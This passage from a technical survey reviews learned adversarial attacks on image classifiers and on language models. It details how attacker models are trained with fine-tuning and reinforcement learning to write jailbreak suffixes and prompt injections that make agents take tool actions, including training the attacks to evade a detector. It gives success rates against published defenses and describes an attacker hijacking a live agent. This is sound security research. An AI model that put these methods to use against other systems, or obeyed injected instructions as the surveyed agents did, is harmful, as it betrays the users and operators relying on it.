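*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) presents RIBA, an attack that deliberately trains a new reinforcement learner for each image and discards it afterward. RIBA is therefore not a learned attack in the sense used here, but it is a useful comparison because it shows how far an attacker can get using only queries on the current image.

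The learner has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor holds a mean and a spread for every color value and draws perturbations from them. The critic is a network with six hidden units that predicts how well a perturbation will do. After each query, RIBA stores the perturbation and its score, updates the critic 40 times on the stored results, and updates the actor 120 times toward perturbations that the critic predicts will do well. The attack replaces further queries with these updates, which run on the attacker's own machine.

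| Undefended target | RIBA: mean queries | Median | Square Attack: mean queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 107 | 50 | 147 | 67 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 239 | 66 | 221 | 31 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 311 | 79 | 204 | 102 |

Both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images in every case. RIBA is clearly better only on the ResNet-18, the model Krone and colleagues used to tune its settings, so some experience did carry over through their choices. Square Attack's lower median on Inception-v3 also comes from its designers, who chose the opening stripes because stripes work well on convolutional networks.

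Krone and colleagues also tried RIBA on one of the top adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The attack succeeded on 18 of 100 images, the same number as PGD with up to 10,000 steps. With so few images, a difference of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

On CIFAR-10, RIBA used 27% fewer queries than Square Attack on average, while the generator of Yin and colleagues cut Square Attack's queries by 83% on an undefended ResNet-110. The two results come from different target models, and Yin and colleagues trained their surrogate on the same data as their target. But when they used a CIFAR-10 surrogate against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the generator still cut Square Attack's mean from 103.8 queries to 47.9, a 54% reduction. On undefended models, prior experience can therefore reduce queries more than making better use of each query's result, though adversarial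 training removed most of that benefit.

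## Language models trained to write adversarial prompts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't adjust it slightly, as they could a pixel value. Gradients give a rough indication of which replacements might help, but the attacker has to test each one.

Text also has no natural perturbation budget. Adding "not" changes a single token and reverses a sentence's meaning, whereas rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact. Attackers therefore work within looser limits, such as a maximum number of added tokens or a requirement that the text be readable. Without a fixed budget, robust accuracy has no clear definition, so researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

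In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a language model to give an answer it should refuse to give. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or other content that the model will read while working for someone else. Many different answers can count as a successful jailbreak, but an injection often targets an agent, a model that can use tools, and has to make it take one particular action, such as sending a payment to the right account. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) explains that jailbreak methods adapt poorly to this task because a generally more compliant model may still not make the required tool call.

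The measured success rate depends on how researchers judge the target's behavior. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) first counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. This test missed harmful replies that opened with an apology and counted some harmless replies as successes. A stricter judge based on GPT-4 lowered the success rates by 10–15%. Benchmarks for agents can avoid much of this problem, because a program can check whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted.

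### Learning from suffixes that a search has found

The standard fixed attack is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to a harmful request and uses the target's gradients to pick token swaps that might make the target begin its reply by agreeing. At each of several hundred steps, it tests a random batch of these swaps and continues from the suffix with the lowest loss.

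In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) found that GCG discards many suffixes that work. In a test with 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, now a very old model, success rose from 20% to 77% when they tried every candidate from the search instead of only the one with the lowest loss. The loss is an average over all the tokens of the desired opening, so it can be low even when the loss on the first token is high. If the first word of the reply begins a refusal, the model usually goes on to refuse.

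AmpleGCG is a language model fine-tuned on successful GCG suffixes to write such suffixes when given a harmful request. To collect the training data, its developers ran GCG on 445 harmful requests and kept the 318 for which it found suffixes that worked on two target models. AmpleGCG is a generator like those for images, except that it learned by imitating another attack's successes. One training run covers all requests to a given target.

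| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Suffixes tried per request | Success on 100 requests | Time for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate search for each request | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| The same, trying every candidate | 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
| GCG, one suffix for all requests | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| The same, trying the best suffix from each step | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |

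The first two rows make GCG look worse than it is. Liao and Sun chose 56 of the 100 test requests because separate GCG searches had already failed on them, so those searches could not score well. The 94% from a shared search is a fairer comparison. AmpleGCG scores five points higher than that and takes about four seconds per request.

The six minutes also exclude the time needed to produce the training data. At the speed in the table, running GCG on 445 requests would take about 540 hours. An attacker who would otherwise run a separate search for every request makes up that time after about 445 requests, but one who is satisfied with the shared suffixes needs only the six-hour search.

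Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, but counted an attack as successful only if two judges both found the reply harmful. This lowered AmpleGCG's success rate from 99% to 90%. Their own version, trained on about a hundred times as many suffixes with a stricter filter, reached 95%.

The suffixes transferred well to some models and badly to others. A version of AmpleGCG trained on suffixes for four open models succeeded on up to 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 but at most 12% of those to GPT-4. Kumar and colleagues also tried their version on a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat protected by circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful content. Their version, trained only on suffixes for the unprotected model, succeeded on none of the 100 test requests and only 10 of a larger set of 520, which included its training requests.

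#### Alternating search with fine-tuning

AmpleGCG's training data comes from a search that knows nothing of the generator. Paulus and colleagues made the two improve each other. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $q$ a suffix and $y$ an agreeable opening for the target's reply. For each request, they look for a suffix that minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{target}}(y \mid x, q) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{read}}(q \mid x).$$

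The first term falls as the target becomes more likely to start its response with $y$. The second falls as an ordinary language model assigns the suffix a higher probability, which favors natural text, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Readability matters to an attacker because a simple filter can catch GCG's suffixes, which look like gibberish.

Training the attacker, AdvPrompter, alternates between two steps:

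1. Build a suffix token by token for each training request. AdvPrompter proposes 48 possible next tokens for each of four partial suffixes, the target's output probabilities supply the loss for each, and the better continuations are more likely to survive.
2. Fine-tune AdvPrompter on the best suffixes found so far.

Early in training, AdvPrompter proposes poor tokens, so the search finds poor suffixes. As AdvPrompter improves, the same small number of proposals includes better tokens, and the search finds better suffixes to train on. Paulus and colleagues describe this as amortized optimization. Training requires the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients.

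The table compares AdvPrompter with a single GCG suffix shared by all requests, using 104 requests that neither was trained on. These figures use the more lenient list of refusal phrases.

| Target | AdvPrompter, 1 attempt | 10 attempts | GCG, 1 attempt | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33.4% | 87.5% | 36.7% | 82.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 19.5% | 67.5% | 29.4% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 96.1% | 46.2% | 99.0% |
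| Falcon-7B | 78.8% | 98.1% | 58.5% | 90.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.0% | 7.7% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

AdvPrompter is about as strong as GCG overall, and it generates readable text. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the hardest target, its success rate within ten attempts rose from 7.7% to 46.1% when Paulus and colleagues first trained it on suffixes found against Vicuna-13B. Training on suffixes for an easier model evidently helped against a harder one, and later researchers built on this idea.

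Like AmpleGCG, AdvPrompter needs one training run per target and then handles any request. It writes a suffix in one or two seconds, while a separate search takes more than 20 minutes. Training against a model of this size took about 16 hours on two GPUs, so if the timings are comparable, the time saved exceeds the training time after fewer than 50 prompts. However, AdvPrompter's success did not carry over well to newer targets. Kumar and colleagues measured a success rate of only 4% on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, compared with 18% and up to 24% for their own generator.

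### Learning from success and failure alone

AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter both depend on a search that requires the target's gradients or output probabilities. Commercial models often expose neither, but the attacker can still see whether an attempt worked, which is the only feedback reinforcement learning needs.

The attacker model is the policy, which assigns a probability to every prompt it could write. It receives a goal $g$ and writes a prompt $p$ token by token, and the target then responds to the whole prompt. The reward $r$ is usually 1 if the response achieves $g$ and 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the policy's weights to raise the average reward. Paulus and colleagues tried an older reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, and got poor results. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward an attempt should earn, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

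Later work mostly uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces that second network with a comparison within a group. The attacker model writes $K$ prompts for the same goal, and each one gets an advantage,

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. Apart from some safeguards that keep each update small, training moves the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction

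$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \hat A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(p_i \mid g),$$

which makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the attacker model makes eight attempts and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The update strongly favors the successful prompt, which gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331, or about 2.65, while each failed prompt gets about −0.38.

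If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The failed attempts use as many queries as successful ones, but the attacker model learns nothing from them, not even which attempt came closest.

Against a strong defense, most groups of eight attempts contain no success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, only about one group in 125 contains a success. Researchers call this reward sparsity. Like gradient masking, it leaves the attacker with no signal to follow.

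### A weaker target to learn from

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker model trained with plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% on the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but stayed near zero on models trained to resist prompt injection. Training on the undefended model first and then switching to a defended one didn't help, because by then the attacker had overfitted to the undefended model. Partway through training on the undefended model, though, the attacker occasionally wrote prompts that also worked on the defended one.

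Their method, RL-Hammer, therefore trains on both targets at once. Each prompt goes to the defended model and to an undefended one, and the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if both attacks succeed,}\\ \alpha & \text{if only the defended model fails,}\\ 1-\alpha & \text{if only the undefended model fails,}\\ 0 & \text{if neither does,}\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Suppose none of eight prompts fools the defended model, but two fool the undefended one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, those two get a reward of 0.5 and an advantage of about 1.73, while the other six get −0.58. The attacker model now has something to learn, and if a later prompt fools both targets, it earns more than a prompt that fools only one.

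Wen and colleagues also removed GRPO's usual penalty for drifting away from the original language model, since an attacker model doesn't need to remain a good general assistant. They rewarded the model only when its prompt followed a set format, which kept it from writing endless repetitive text.

The RL-Hammer experiments used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent has one tool for the user's task and one that the attacker wants it to use. The attacker model trained on 310 injection goals and made a single attempt on each of 100 others. The attacker in each row of the table was trained against a different model together with the undefended Llama. Meta-SecAlign is a family of models fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions.

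| Trained against | Meta-SecAlign-70B | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 99% | 11% | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 98% | 1% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 63% | 63% | 72% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 63% | 0% | 92% | 10% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 45% | 26% | 0% | 24% | 77% |

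Fixed templates succeeded on at most 5% of the goals against any of these five models, so training greatly raised the success rate when the attacker could practice on the target. An attacker trained against one defended model handles new goals without retraining, but it may not work on a new model. The success rate did not drop when the attacker trained against Meta-SecAlign-8B was used on that model's larger relative. Against GPT-5, however, only the attacker trained on GPT-5 itself had much success, and all the others scored 0% or 1%.

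InjecAgent is an easy setting because the agent has few tools to choose from. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with many more tools, RL-Hammer succeeded on 51% of tests against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The highest rates an attack could be expected to reach are about 63% and 40%, because that is how often the agents completed the attacker's instruction when Wen and colleagues gave it openly, as if the user had asked. RL-Hammer also worked as a jailbreak, with success rates of 99% and 97% on the same two models.

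Each trained attacker tended to settle on one pattern and wrap it around every goal, though different training runs settled on different patterns. Wen and colleagues point out that someone could copy the pattern and use it without the attacker model. This would be a fixed attack that a machine had discovered, much like the attacks written by the agent in *Claudini*.

Rewards for variety didn't solve this. The attacker model raised its diversity scores by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant questions, while the core of the prompt stayed the same. A reward for avoiding detection worked far better. A detector based on GPT-4o-mini caught 85% of the original attacks, but none after the attacker was trained further against it. The attacker's success rate on the undefended Llama fell only from 100% to 97%.

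The main drawback of training an attacker this way is the number of queries it takes. With 310 goals, eight attempts per goal and 40 passes through the data, one attacker sends about 99,000 prompts to each of its targets. A provider could notice and block the account sending them long before training ended. Some newer defenses may also resist attacks for longer. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a single case in which RL-Hammer defeated an undefended Llama model after 20 passes but failed against the defended version.

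### Comparing one failure with another

Chen and colleagues get a training signal from failed attempts without using a second target. Their method, AutoInject, keeps the best suffix found so far and asks another language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, whether each new suffix looks more likely to succeed. The probability that this feedback model assigns to "yes" becomes a score between 0 and 1. The full reward for a suffix is

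$$R = 0.7\,r_{\text{attack}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{task}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{compare}},$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ records whether the injection worked, $r_{\text{task}}$ records whether the agent also finished the user's own task, and $r_{\text{compare}}$ is the comparison score. The weight $\gamma$ starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.1 by the time the attack has used half its queries.

Suppose all eight suffixes in a group fail and the agent finishes the user's task every time. If the feedback model gives one suffix a score of 0.6 and the other seven 0.4, their advantages are 2.65 and −0.38, the same as if the first had succeeded. The value of $\gamma$ has no effect here because it cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. As long as every attempt fails, the attacker model learns only from the scores of a feedback model that has no access to the target's internals.

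The comparison score seems to help. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, AutoInject succeeded in 36.57% of cases against GPT-5-nano, compared with 25.00% without the score and 19.44% with the score but no training of the attacker model. Against GPT-4.1-nano, which is easier to attack, removing the score lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points, since real successes were common enough to learn from.

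#### Trained separately for every input

AutoInject trains a fresh copy of its 1.5-billion-parameter attacker model for every pair of user task and injection goal, with up to 260 queries to the target each time. Like the image attack RIBA, it isn't a learned attack in this mode, because nothing carries over to the next pair. The approach suits an attacker with a few specific goals. RL-Hammer's 99,000 training prompts equal the maximum query budget of about 380 AutoInject runs.

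The table shows success rates on all 949 pairs in AgentDojo. The random search uses the same scoring and number of queries as AutoInject but changes tokens at random.

| Target | Best template | Random search | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.60% | 34.04% | 58.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.87% | 45.84% | 50.37% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.48% | 45.03% | 47.97% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.60% | 4.84% | 11.49% |

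Much of AutoInject's lead over the templates comes from having many tries at each pair, as the random search shows. Training the attacker model raised the success rate by 24 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash and more than doubled it on GPT-5-nano, but added only three to five points on the other two models. Chen and colleagues also compared AutoInject with their own version of an evolutionary search from Nasr and colleagues' 2025 study of adaptive attacks on published defenses. The two methods were about equal on small open models, and AutoInject was well ahead on GPT-5-nano. However, both methods used the same small language model to write suffixes in this comparison, while the original search used a much stronger model and three times as many queries.

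Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, AutoInject succeeded on seven of 32 pairs (21.88%) and the best template on one (3.12%). The sample was small, and its pairs were chosen from the hardest in the benchmark. RL-Hammer's 99% success rate on the same model can't be compared with these results because it comes from InjecAgent, a much easier benchmark.

#### Reusing the suffixes

A suffix that AutoInject found for one pair can also work for others, and in that case it counts as something learned. Chen and colleagues applied suffixes trained on five banking pairs against GPT-5-nano to other tasks and models without changing them. They trained RL-Hammer on 114 banking tasks, also against GPT-5-nano.

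On eight pairs from all four parts of AgentDojo, the reused suffixes succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48.3% on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0% and 25.0% for RL-Hammer. RL-Hammer did better on GPT-5-nano itself, succeeding 25.0% of the time compared with 10.0% for the reused suffixes, because two of the eight pairs resembled its training tasks.

Eight pairs is a very small sample, and the results are unstable. In another test, with one injection goal and 16 banking tasks, the reused suffixes succeeded only 1.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The suffixes also follow a hand-written template that already works on some models. The transfer results do not include a score for that template alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the transfer comes from the learned part. On the full benchmark, the most effective recurring suffix worked on 70 of 949 pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

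### Keeping the search varied

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, kept the reward of 0 or 1 and changed how GRPO uses it. They found that sparse rewards hinder training even when a few attempts succeed, because the attacker model starts to repeat the wording of those few prompts. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, collapses. Once the prompts in a group are nearly the same, they tend to succeed or fail together, so the advantages fall to zero and learning stops.

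PISmith adds a bonus for entropy, but only when entropy drops below a set level, because a constant bonus would push the attacker model toward random text. The bonus is up to ten times as strong when successes are rare. A second change gives more weight to the successes that do occur. If fewer than half of the attempts in a group succeed, PISmith multiplies the advantage of each successful one by

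$$1 + 4\cdot\frac{0.5-\bar r}{0.5}.$$

With one success in eight, the factor is 4, and the successful prompt's advantage rises from 2.65 to about 10.6, while the advantage of each failure stays at −0.38. When all eight attempts fail, there is no success to amplify, so PISmith still needs an occasional one by chance. The entropy bonus makes a success more likely by keeping the attempts varied.

The two changes depend on each other. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, plain GRPO had an average success rate of 5% with a single attempt. PISmith reached 87% with both changes, 57% without the extra weight on successes, and 9% without the entropy bonus.

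#### Results on eight defenses

Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker model on 100 question-answering examples from one data set. They tested it on 13 benchmarks, including summaries, web search results and long documents, with injected tasks such as inserting a phishing link or faking a system failure. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the target had followed the injected instruction.

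Each figure in the table is an average over the 13 benchmarks. "Strategy search" is a hand-designed attack in which a language model rewrites the prompt for each input, using a list of known tricks and the target's responses. "Normal task accuracy" is the defended model's accuracy without an attack.

| Defense | Normal task accuracy | Best template | Strategy search | PISmith, 1 attempt | PISmith, 10 attempts |
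|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| Sandwich | 74% | 76% | 97% | 91% | 99% |
| Instructional | 73% | 83% | 98% | 92% | 99% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 37% | 58% | 49% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% | 79% | 82% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 30% | 92% | 89% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 26% | 45% | 52% | 63% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | – | 7% | 21% | 87% | 100% |

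Sandwich and Instructional only add reminders to the prompt, and they did little against any of the stronger attacks. PromptArmor and DataFilter try to remove injected text, and the next three try to detect it. These seven protect the same small Qwen model, while Meta-SecAlign-8B is a different model with the defense trained into it. DataFilter and DataSentinel were the most effective defenses, but also reduced the model's performance on normal tasks the most.

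PISmith's advantage is clearest on Meta-SecAlign-8B, where RL-Hammer averaged 48% with one attempt and 70% with ten. The difference was largest on a set of questions about long documents, where the user's instructions allow only the answer in the reply. PISmith succeeded on 61% of these with one attempt, and RL-Hammer on 1%. On most of the other defenses, the strategy search did at least as well as a single attempt by PISmith, although it used an average of 114 queries per input when measured on Meta-SecAlign-8B.

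PISmith offsets its 15,000 training queries after about 144 inputs, according to the amortization formula, if it makes ten attempts on each. However, training contributed less to the attack than these results suggest, because the instruction that Yin and colleagues gave to all the trained attackers already proposed a way to disguise the injected request.

PISmith trains one attacker for a given defended model and then uses it on any input. Twelve of the 13 benchmarks were new to the attacker, so the results are good evidence that it transfers to new tasks. They don't include tests of whether an attacker trained against one defense works against another. Adding training examples from two more data sets raised the average one-attempt success rate on Meta-SecAlign-8B from 87% to 99%, which suggests that some of the earlier failures came from narrow training data.

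The same was true for agents. On AgentDojo, an attacker trained only on office tasks succeeded in 24% of cases against GPT-5-nano with one attempt and 38% with ten. Training on a second benchmark as well raised these rates to 52% and 75%. Some of the office tasks were also in the test, so success on entirely new tasks may be lower.

### One attacker for many targets

Each of these attackers trained against one main target, sometimes alongside an easier model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained against a collection of models that were learning to resist it. GPT‑Red received a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders received one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT‑Red had to find new ones. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to look for weaknesses in its browser agent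 (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025), but it trained GPT‑Red with as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs.

During an attack, GPT‑Red sends a prompt, reads the response and tries again, whereas RL-Hammer and PISmith write their prompts without seeing how the target responds. In scenarios absent from its training, GPT‑Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. After practicing on a simulation, it also took over a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, changing prices and canceling another customer's order.

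OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections. The same attacker therefore supplied both the training prompts and the test. A stricter test would be to train a new attacker against the finished model, as Hayes and Danezis did with their retrained image classifiers.

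## Do learned attacks work on defenses they were not trained on?

The main promise of learned attacks is that experience with old models helps on new ones. Training a new attacker against every finished model is a strict test, but it gives up this benefit. To test whether experience carries over, researchers freeze an attack and try it on something absent from its training. Studies differ so much in what they change that two results described as "transfer to unseen models" may have little in common.

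### Six ways a target can be new

| What is new | What stays the same | Why a frozen attack might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The model | It memorized its training images or requests |
| Number of steps | The model and the kind of input | It learned a schedule that suits short runs |
| Weights | Architecture, data and training method | It fitted accidents of one training run |
| Architecture | Data and training method | It relies on features that only some networks use |
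| Data set | The kind of defense | Image sizes, classes and typical gradients differ |
| Defense mechanism | Perhaps the underlying model | Attacks fail for a different reason |

The order is only a rough guide to difficulty. One of Baluja and Fischer's generators failed on most images when only the target model's weights changed, while the search controllers of Yatsura and colleagues still helped on new data sets.

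Defenses differ in their mechanism, meaning how they make attacks fail. *Keep It Real* (2025) sorts image defenses into changes to the network's architecture, adversarial training, and purification, which tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) tests five defenses: adversarial training, a denoiser trained on the classifier's internal features, randomized smoothing (which combines predictions for many noisy copies of an image), and two purifiers, including DiffPure.

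Adversarial training leaves an ordinary classifier with usable gradients, whereas smoothing makes the classifier's outputs noisy and purification puts another long computation in front of it. An update rule trained only on clean, informative gradients has had no chance to learn how to attack smoothing or purification.

A new defense mechanism usually comes with new weights and often a new architecture. Few researchers attack the same underlying model with and without the defense, which they need to do to find out which change mattered.

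### The argument for generalization

The case for expecting learned attacks to work on new defenses rests on three premises:

1. Attacks on different defended models are similar problems, so a rule that solves one helps with the others.
2. The models used in training are varied enough to show what those problems have in common.
3. The defenses that the attack will meet later come from the same distribution as the ones in its training.

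The last premise carries a lot of weight. Let $S(f)$ be the frozen attack's success rate on model $f$, let $P$ be the distribution of training models and $P'$ the distribution of future ones. Then

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P'}\,S(f)-\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\,S(f)\,\big|\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}(P,P'),$$

where the total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $P'$ give to any one set of models. If 30% of future defenses use a mechanism that never occurs in training, the distance is at least 0.3, and average success could fall by 30 points or more. If all of them do, the distance is 1 and the bound rules nothing out.

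Better training can help with the first two premises. The most careful attempt is Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack (MAMA), which Yang and colleagues published in 2021.

### How Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack works

MAMA keeps PGD's loop and replaces the sign function with a recurrent network $m$:

$$(u_t,\,h_{t+1})=m_\phi\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y),\,h_t\big),\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi(x_t+\alpha u_t).$$

The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which has trained gates that control what it keeps in memory, adds to it and outputs. It has two layers of 20 units and roughly 5,000 parameters, compared with 120 in Xiong and Hsieh's rule. Like that rule, it processes each color value separately, so it can attack images of any size. The defended models' weights stay fixed while the LSTM trains.

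#### A gradient that ignores the projection

The projection makes training harder because it blocks gradients. In the two-pixel example at the start, PGD's second step took a pixel to 0.54 and the projection moved it back to 0.53. A slightly larger step would also have ended at 0.53, so the derivative of the result with respect to the step is zero, and that pixel contributes no gradient to the outer loop. Strong attacks push many pixels to the limit, so much of the training signal would be lost.

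Yang and colleagues use a straight-through gradient. The attack applies the projection as usual, but the outer loop treats its derivative as 1. This keeps the gradient from vanishing but makes it somewhat less accurate, since the rule may get credit for a move that the projection canceled.

#### A pull toward PGD

An untrained LSTM makes useless moves, so Yang and colleagues also reward it for staying near PGD's direction. For a set of defenses $F$, the training objective has the form

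$$J(\phi;F)=\mathbb{E}_{f\in F}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[L(f(x_t),y)-\lambda\,d(u_t,s_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the direction PGD would take and $d$ measures how far the network's direction $u_t$ is from it. The default $\lambda$ is 0.1. On HYDRA, a robust network with many of its connections removed, a positive $\lambda$ made training faster and the final attack stronger than $\lambda=0$ did. Larger values sped up training further without changing the end result much.

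The pull probably helps on new defenses too, because it keeps the rule close to PGD wherever training did not push it strongly away. For the same reason, the rule shares PGD's weaknesses.

#### Rehearsing for a new defense

To make the rule general, Yang and colleagues simulate the arrival of an unseen defense during training. They start with a pool of four defended models. Each round sets one aside at random and then runs as follows:

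1. Attack a batch of images on each of the other three models, $\hat F$, and compute the objective.
2. Take a trial step that improves the rule on those three, $\phi'=\phi+\beta\nabla J(\phi;\hat F)$.
3. Attack images on the fourth model, $\bar F$, with the trial rule $\phi'$.
4. Discard the trial step, and change the original $\phi$ so as to raise $J(\phi;\hat F)+\mu J(\phi';\bar F)$.

The three models form the meta-train set, and the fourth is the meta-test set. A change that improves the attack on those three but worsens it on the fourth now lowers the second part of the score.

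### What the rehearsal rewards

A first-order expansion shows how this differs from simply training on all four models together. Write $\hat J$ for the objective on the three and $\bar J$ for the objective on the fourth. For a small trial step,

$$\bar J(\phi+\beta\nabla\hat J)\approx\bar J(\phi)+\beta\,\nabla\hat J\cdot\nabla\bar J,$$

so the whole objective is approximately

$$\hat J(\phi)+\mu\bar J(\phi)+\mu\beta\,\nabla\hat J\cdot\nabla\bar J.$$

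The first two terms amount to ordinary training on every model in the pool. The last term is the inner product of two gradients, which is positive when a change that helps on the three models also helps on the fourth.

Suppose the rule has two parameters, and two settings of them give equally strong attacks on two defenses. At setting A, the gradients for the two defenses are (3, 1) and (2, 1), and their inner product is 3×2 + 1×1 = 7. At setting B, they are (3, 1) and (−2, 1), and their inner product is −5. MAMA favors A, where a small gradient step that improves the attack on one defense also improves it on the other. *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack* applies a similar idea to perturbations. It draws models from a pool, simulates a white-box attack and then a black-box one, and narrows the gap between their gradient directions.

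Agreement among the training defenses is a reasonable sign that the rule has learned something general, but only about defenses like them. The extra term is also small. Yang and colleagues set $\mu$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.0001, so it would contribute 0.0007 at setting A in the example. Real gradients may be much larger than the ones in the example, but with such a small coefficient, MAMA could easily behave much like ordinary joint training.

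### Gains of a few images in ten thousand

Yang and colleagues first trained a separate optimizer for each of four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The table gives robust accuracy after 20 steps at a budget of 8/255. The hand-written rules besides PGD were two momentum methods and Adam.

| Defense | PGD | Best hand-written rule | Optimizer trained on this defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 58.73% | 58.69% | 58.57% |
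| Pre-training | 56.77% | 56.77% | 56.63% |
| Overfitting | 54.27% | 54.27% | 54.13% |
| FastAT | 46.69% | 46.69% | 46.54% |

The learned rule beat PGD by 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points and the best hand-written rule by 0.12 to 0.15, or about a dozen images out of 10,000. It did better on every model, and it also improved other attacks when it replaced their update rule. The gain was 0.07 to 0.13 points in the two strongest of these attacks and up to 0.49 points with AutoAttack's adaptive step sizes. A convolutional attack network in the style of Baluja and Fischer did worse than PGD on all four models.

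The learned optimizers generalized to new images and longer attacks. Optimizers trained on 1,000 images did about as well on the full test set as those trained on all 10,000, and rules trained for 20 steps still outperformed PGD when the attack ran for 100 steps.

New defenses were harder for the learned attacks. In the next test, Yang and colleagues trained optimizers on four adversarially trained models (TRADES, AWP, Unlabeled and HYDRA) and attacked four other models. "Best single" is the best of four optimizers that each trained on one model, and "joint" is one optimizer trained on all four without the rehearsal. The PGD figures come from the previous test, which covered two of the same models.

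| Unseen defense | PGD | Best single | Joint | MAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 56.77% | 56.84% | 56.79% | 56.74% |
| BoT | – | 56.01% | 55.98% | 55.93% |
| PGD-AT | – | 50.82% | 50.80% | 50.75% |
| FastAT | 46.69% | 46.77% | 46.75% | 46.69% |

MAMA beats the joint optimizer by 0.04 to 0.07 points across this and two other choices of training models, so the rehearsal helps. But MAMA barely improves on PGD. With this choice of training models, it gains 0.03 points on one model and nothing on the other, and the other two choices give gains of at most 0.03 and 0.01 on those models. The two simpler kinds of learned optimizer are weaker than PGD.

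This comparison is valid only if the two tests used the same settings. Yang and colleagues report the same number of steps and the same step size for both, but they name the loss only for the first. Optimizers trained directly on these two defenses gained 0.14 and 0.15 points. If the second test used the same loss as the first, most of what an optimizer learned in 20-step attacks was therefore specific to the model it trained on.

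### Twelve defenses

The largest test ran a much stronger attack on 12 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, with 100 steps and 20 restarts for each image. It used the MAMA optimizer trained on TRADES, AWP, Unlabeled and HYDRA. Every restart began with output-diversified initialization (ODI), which moves the image to push the classifier's outputs in a random direction. This gives more varied starting points than random noise does.

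The 12 models include all four of those training models, so separating them from the other eight shows how much less effective the attack is on models it was not trained on. The figures below show how many points lower MAMA's robust accuracy is, on average.

| Targets | Lower than AutoAttack by | Lower than ODI with PGD steps by |
|---|---|---|
| The four training models | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| The eight others | 0.12 | 0.12 |
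| All 12 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

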